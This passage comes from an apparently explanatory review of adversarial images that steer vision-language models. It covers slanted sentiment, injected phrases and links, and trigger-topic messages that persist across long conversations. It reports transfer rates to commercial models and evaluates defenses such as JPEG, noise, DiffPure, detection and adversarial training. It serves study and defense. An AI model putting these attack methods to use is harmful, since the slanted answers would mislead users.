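The standard for success was lenient. A description counted if it scored at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the target picture. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the success rate of a stronger version of VISTA, which queries the victim model, from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude. Three human judges mostly agreed with the lenient scores, so the models were describing something like the target, but often without its details. With the version that makes no queries, only 19% of GPT-5's descriptions and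 10% of Claude's contained all three of the target's keywords.

VISTA's success is consistent with the two-network argument. Image encoders arrange their vectors differently, but they all learn to distinguish dogs from pandas, so if eight encoders represent an altered image as a dog, a ninth may well do the same. A slant doesn't correspond to anything so obvious in the picture. This too is an inference, but it would explain why replacing an image's content transfers better than steering its interpretation.

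An attacker could try to slant an answer by making the assistant mistake the image's content for something else, such as a falling share price for a rising one. The assistant would then misreport the chart, which violates the beta condition, and a user looking at the same chart could notice the error.

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more OpenAI models with an attack called SimVLA. It succeeded on 73% of picture-caption pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 72% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but on 35% for GPT-5 Nano and 50% for GPT-5 Mini. For the larger GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the rates were 56% and 45% on a smaller set of pairs. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of pictures alone, because the attack also replaces one word of the caption. The attack counts as successful when the model answers that the picture and caption do not match, but that answer may be correct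 if the new word is wrong. Ren and colleagues report no rates for these models on the original pairs, or on the changed caption with a clean picture.

Neither paper tested whether an adversarial image can make a commercial model slant its answer while still describing the picture correctly. The negative GPT-4o result is more direct evidence on that question.

### Other pictures

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a perturbation made for one picture still worked when added to another. They left the study of patches that could go on any image to future research. An attack with a reusable perturbation would need much less computation, since the attacker would not have to repeat the optimisation for each picture.

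In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to transfer a hidden message to new photographs. They first optimised an artificial-looking image that pushed several open VLMs towards a chosen phrase, such as a web address, whatever the question. A ready-made network then converted that image into faint noise of at most 16/255, which they could add to any photograph. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer about the clean photograph and one about the altered version.

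The wording of 66.4% of the answers changed, according to an automatic comparison. But only 50 of the 6,615 answers, or 0.76%, contained anything related to the attacker's message, and only two contained it word for word. Most of the successes involved screenshots or documents, where a web address or an account number would seem normal. One model, BLIP-2, showed no change, even though the researchers had used it to make the images.

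Counting every changed answer as a success would therefore have overstated this attack's success rate about ninetyfold. But the low figure applies to this combination of methods. Liu and Lao note that the second network partly erases the message, and a general tone might survive the conversion better than an exact phrase.

*Preference Hijacking* (2025) reports much better results with reusable perturbations. Its method, Phi, uses a contrastive objective, which raises the probability of answers with the attacker's preference relative to answers without it. Zhang and colleagues only raise the probability of the slanted answers, so much of the optimisation may go into words that any sensible answer would contain. A contrastive objective should focus it on the differences between the answers. On LLaVA, in a task about cities, Phi raised the measured rate of the attacker's preference from 18.5%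 to 74.1%. The perturbation can also be a border or a patch, which an attacker can add to different pictures without optimising each one again. Borders and patches are easier to see than faint noise, though they may pass as decoration.

*Preference Hijacking* also claims that meta-instructions produce only fixed content. This is true of the added sentence in the spam and link objectives, but not of sentiment or political bias, where the answers vary with the question and nearly all stay relevant. The paper's main tables also don't include the original method as a baseline. Phi may well be the stronger attack, but the two sets of results come from different tasks, so they can't show whether it is.

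### Longer conversations

Zhang and colleagues scored only answers to separate questions, so their claim that a whole conversation will follow the meta-instruction remains untested. With the adversarial image, MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers 44% of the time. If each answer in a conversation were independent, the first five would all be positive less than 2% of the time. At least one would be positive about 94% of the time, compared with 63% for a clean picture. A user would probably encounter the slant at some point, but not in every reply.

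Each answer in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, because the model reads its previous replies along with the new question. One slanted reply could make the next more likely to be slanted, much as the forced first reply influenced later ones in the 2023 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. But the text grows with every turn while the picture stays the same, so the picture's influence might fade.

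*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this competition between text and picture. The researchers studied images that force a fixed reply, and measured how much weight, or attention, a model gave to the picture and to the question while writing. Attention stayed mainly on the picture when an image optimised for one question also worked on another, but moved back towards the text when the image failed. The researchers then optimised images specifically to keep the model's attention on the picture. On the open model InternVL-2.5, a standard attack worked in 93% of trials with its original question but in only 3.5% with questions unrelated to the picture. The new method worked in 96% of trials with unrelated questions.

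The same technique would work poorly for a meta-instruction, because a slanted answer still has to respond to the question. Strengthening the image's influence could make the slant last longer but also make the answers less relevant.

*Visual Memory Injection* (February 2026) tests adversarial images in long conversations. A model shown one of its images answers normally until the user raises a trigger topic, then gives a fixed message chosen by the attacker. The attack worked on Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision models even after more than 25 turns on unrelated subjects. An image can therefore keep its effect through a long conversation, which makes the claim of Zhang and colleagues more plausible. But delivering one message on one topic is easier than slanting every answer, because the model can answer normally in all the other turns and the message does not have to adapt to what the user asks.

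The images also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models used to make them, which agrees with the soft-prompt experiments of Gupta and colleagues. Many companies build their assistants by fine-tuning an open model, so an attacker who optimises an image on the public original could reach users of those assistants without access to the fine-tuned models.

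## Which defenses stop these images, and which fail?

Companies that run chatbots already screen many of their inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues mention Llama Guard, a language model that recognises unsafe inputs and outputs, and Lakera, a commercial service that detects malicious inputs. Such filters are poorly suited to self-interpreting images. An input filter typically looks for a written instruction, but these images contain only a pattern of pixel values that takes effect inside the model. An output filter looks for content that breaks a rule, such as hate speech or dangerous advice, and an optimistic interpretation of a falling share price doesn't break any. To detect the slant, the filter would need the model's answer about the clean image for comparison.

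Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about the slanted answers their attack produces in *Phi*, the paper on Preference Hijacking. Neither group reports running a filter on its images or answers, so the argument is untested. It is still convincing for sentiment and political bias, but weaker for spam and links, where a provider could look for repeated sentences and suspicious addresses.

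Warning the model doesn't help much either. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added a sentence to LLaVA's prompt saying that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial. The gains were marginal against a strong attack meant to ruin the model's captions.

### Cleaning the picture

A provider can also alter every picture before the model processes it, to try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the content. JPEG compression stores the fine detail in a picture less precisely than the broad shapes. People hardly notice the loss, but a perturbation may depend on that detail. Adding Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by a small random amount. DiffPure adds noise and then uses a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use, to reconstruct a clean picture.

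Zhang and colleagues tested all three on MiniGPT-4 in 2025. The table gives the percentage of answers with the intended sentiment. As in the transfer results, a sum of about 100 suggests that the chosen slant makes no difference.

| Picture | Defense | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 18 | 16 | 66 | 100 |
| Self-interpreting | None | 44 | 33 | 70 | 147 |
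| Self-interpreting | JPEG | 23 | 10 | 63 | 96 |
| Self-interpreting | Gaussian noise | 66 | 32 | 64 | 162 |
| Self-interpreting | DiffPure | 23 | 11 | 72 | 106 |
| With visible patch | None | 54 | 33 | 67 | 154 |
| With visible patch | JPEG | 52 | 26 | 70 | 148 |
| With visible patch | Gaussian noise | 55 | 32 | 69 | 156 |
| With visible patch | DiffPure | 25 | 18 | 68 | 111 |

JPEG compression and DiffPure both work well against the original attack. They bring the positive rate close to its level for clean images and the negative rate below its level for clean images, which suggests that little of the attacker's chosen slant survives.

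On the published numbers, Gaussian noise did not stop the attack, although Zhang and colleagues write that the results for noise are similar and that all three defenses block it. With noise, the positive rate was 66%, higher than with no defense, and the negative rate barely moved, from 33% to 32%. The 66% could be a misprint, since it is also the neutral rate for clean pictures, but that would not explain the negative rate. Nor can the noise simply have made MiniGPT-4's answers more positive, because the negative rate would then have fallen further.

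Noise did much better in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, who attacked LLaVA with perturbations of at most 8/255 meant to spoil its captions and answers. Adding random noise raised the model's scores from near zero to roughly those of models trained to resist such attacks, and lowered them only slightly on clean pictures. The defense still worked when the attacker had prepared for noise of that strength, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defense. The noise seems to push an altered picture back towards its original, since the cosine similarity between their embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the researchers added more noise. Zhang and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large, so their noise may have been too weak.

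JPEG compression was also less effective in the 2024 version of the meta-instruction paper. It lowered the positive rate from 62% to 41%, still above the 23% for clean pictures. The researchers nevertheless described the attack as defeated by simple defenses such as JPEG.

Many social networks compress uploaded pictures, which might remove much of an adversarial image's effect before anyone sees it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

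### Attacks that allow for the defense

These results apply to an attacker who ignores the defense. Zhang and colleagues expected that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, could usually get past this kind of cleaning. In 2024 they tried to train images that would survive JPEG compression, using a technique that had worked against other vision-language models. The new images did not steer the model even without compression, and the researchers concluded that image soft prompts are "somewhat brittle and difficult to train robustly".

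The 2025 version reports a different attack that puts a visible patch in the picture. JPEG compression lowered its positive rate only from 54% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues write that the patch improved the attack against every defense they evaluated, but the table shows a clear improvement only against JPEG. With noise, the positive rate was lower than for the original attack. With DiffPure, the patch produced 25% positive and 18% negative answers, close to the clean rates.

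DiffPure stopped both versions of the attack, but Zhang and colleagues note that it assumes pictures resemble those its diffusion model was trained on, and that other pictures may require retraining. A model trained on photographs might well distort a share-price chart, where even a small distortion matters.

The patch also gives up the attack's main advantage because people can see it, and it may change what they think the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues have not demonstrated an image that is both inconspicuous and able to survive cleaning, and they call this an open problem. Their failed attempt is only weak evidence that such an image can't be made, since they tried one technique and describe their tests of defenses and adaptive attacks as preliminary.

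### What cleaning costs

Lan and colleagues tested image cleaning at several strengths on LLaVA, which shows how much protection a provider can gain and what it must give up. They asked multiple-choice questions and counted how often the model picked the attacker's preferred answer. They made the faint perturbation, of at most 16/255, for one city photograph, and tested the reusable patch and border on new landscape photographs.

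| Defense | Faint perturbation | Patch | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, no defense | 18.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| None | 74.1% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 48.2% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 29.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Shrinking to half size | 31.5% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Enlarging to double size | 61.1% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Weaker noise | 42.6% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Stronger noise | 20.4% | 38.3% | 35.0% |

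Every defense weakened the attack, but light cleaning left much of it in place. At JPEG quality 80, the faint perturbation kept more than half of its gain over the clean picture. Only the stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 40, removed nearly all of that gain. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, this noise typically changed them by more than the perturbation could. For the patch and the border, even the stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 100, did not bring the rate down to the clean level.

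The remaining differences for the patch and border are small. The landscape test had 60 questions, so the gap of about five percentage points between the border at JPEG quality 30 and the clean pictures is three answers. Multiple-choice questions may also understate the attack's effect. Without defenses, the patch raised the multiple-choice rate by only 17 points, but it raised the average open-ended score from 1.10 to 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. Lan and colleagues do not report open-ended scores with the defenses on, although users mostly ask open-ended questions.

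Stronger cleaning also damages the picture. Lan and colleagues show the loss of detail in example images but do not measure how much worse LLaVA's ordinary answers become. The damage would probably matter most for charts, screenshots and documents. Halving a picture's width and height shrinks 12-pixel-high letters to 6 pixels, a size the newer models in the Cisco tests could not read reliably. Cleaning light enough to keep the lettering readable would also preserve any instruction an attacker wrote into the picture in legible words.

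Lan and colleagues add that a provider can enforce cleaning only on its own service. People who run an open model on their own computers get no protection unless they install the cleaning step themselves. They are also the easiest targets, because the attacker can download the same model, optimise the picture on it and check that the picture works before posting it.

### Detecting an altered picture

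A provider could try to detect altered images instead of cleaning every image. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone flips, blurs or compresses it, so an image encoder should give the copy an embedding similar to the original's. An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so the same changes may disrupt it. An unusually large difference between the embeddings of an image and its copies would then be a warning sign.

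Zhang and colleagues tested this with six kinds of copy and all twelve meta-instructions. On MiniGPT-4, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its copies was 0.860 for clean pictures and 0.605 for altered ones. On InstructBLIP, the averages were 0.496 and 0.310. On LLaVA they were much closer, at 0.452 and 0.396. The LLaVA ranges within one standard deviation of the average were 0.278 to 0.626 for clean pictures and 0.243 to 0.549 for altered ones, so most values could belong to either group.

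The averages combine very different results for different kinds of copy. On MiniGPT-4, flipping the picture separated clean pictures from altered ones well (similarities of 0.990 and 0.706), but blurring hardly did (0.621 and 0.549). On LLaVA, changing the colours gave the opposite of the expected result, with altered pictures more similar to their copies (0.407) than clean ones were (0.337). A detector would therefore need copies chosen for its encoder. For LLaVA, noise may be a better choice than any of the six, because Malik and colleagues found that it moved the embeddings of adversarial images much further than those of clean ones. However, their adversarial images were designed to spoil answers rather than slant them.

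Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, the share of clean pictures that a detector would wrongly flag. A provider needs one because nearly all the pictures users submit are harmless. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of clean pictures. Among a million pictures, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so the provider could hardly refuse every flagged picture. The fifteen pictures in the main experiments are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector might also wrongly flag charts, memes and heavily edited photographs.

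Zhang and colleagues also did not try to evade the detector. An image trained to survive compression would still have to affect the model after being compressed, which would probably make the embeddings of the original and the compressed copy more alike. If so, an image that survived compression would also be more likely to evade the detector.

### Training models to resist

In adversarial training, developers show a model perturbed images so that it learns to handle them correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not test this method. They preferred defenses that a provider can add to an existing model, partly because almost no developers of large models had adopted adversarial training. They suggest that one reason may be that it lowers accuracy, and cite work in which a robust training method significantly reduced accuracy even on CIFAR, a basic test with small photographs.

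Newer work has made this trade-off much smaller. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reported significant benefits from encoders that were adversarially trained at large scale on images and text together. Malik and colleagues measured the trade-off in LLaVA. The table gives average caption scores, which measure agreement with human-written captions, and average accuracy on questions about images. The attack is the strongest they used, with a bound of 8/255.

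| Version of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6% | 0% |
| FARE, an earlier robust encoder | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

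With the newer encoder, LLaVA lost about 4 points on clean captions and 3 on questions, much less than with FARE, and withstood the attack far better. A larger encoder of the same type scored 100.0 on clean captions, almost the same as the ordinary one. Lost accuracy is therefore a weaker argument against robust models than it was. The ability to read text in pictures suffers somewhat more. Accuracy on questions about such text fell from 42.9% to 39.0% with the newer encoder, and to 36.3% when LLaVA was also adversarially trained.

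Adversarial training helps a vision-language model only if its encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder, the model's clean scores fell sharply and it gained no resistance to the strong attack. This makes the approach practical mainly for developers building a new model, since FARE, which is designed to stay compatible with existing models, resists attacks less well.

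Most of these attacks tried to make LLaVA give any wrong answer. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to force particular captions, which is closer to what a meta-instruction does. The attack succeeded nearly every time with the ordinary encoder and, at 8/255, most of the time with FARE, but the newer encoder largely suppressed it. This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to self-interpreting images, which use a perturbation bound four times the largest in these tests and only need to change how the model talks about a picture it has recognised correctly.
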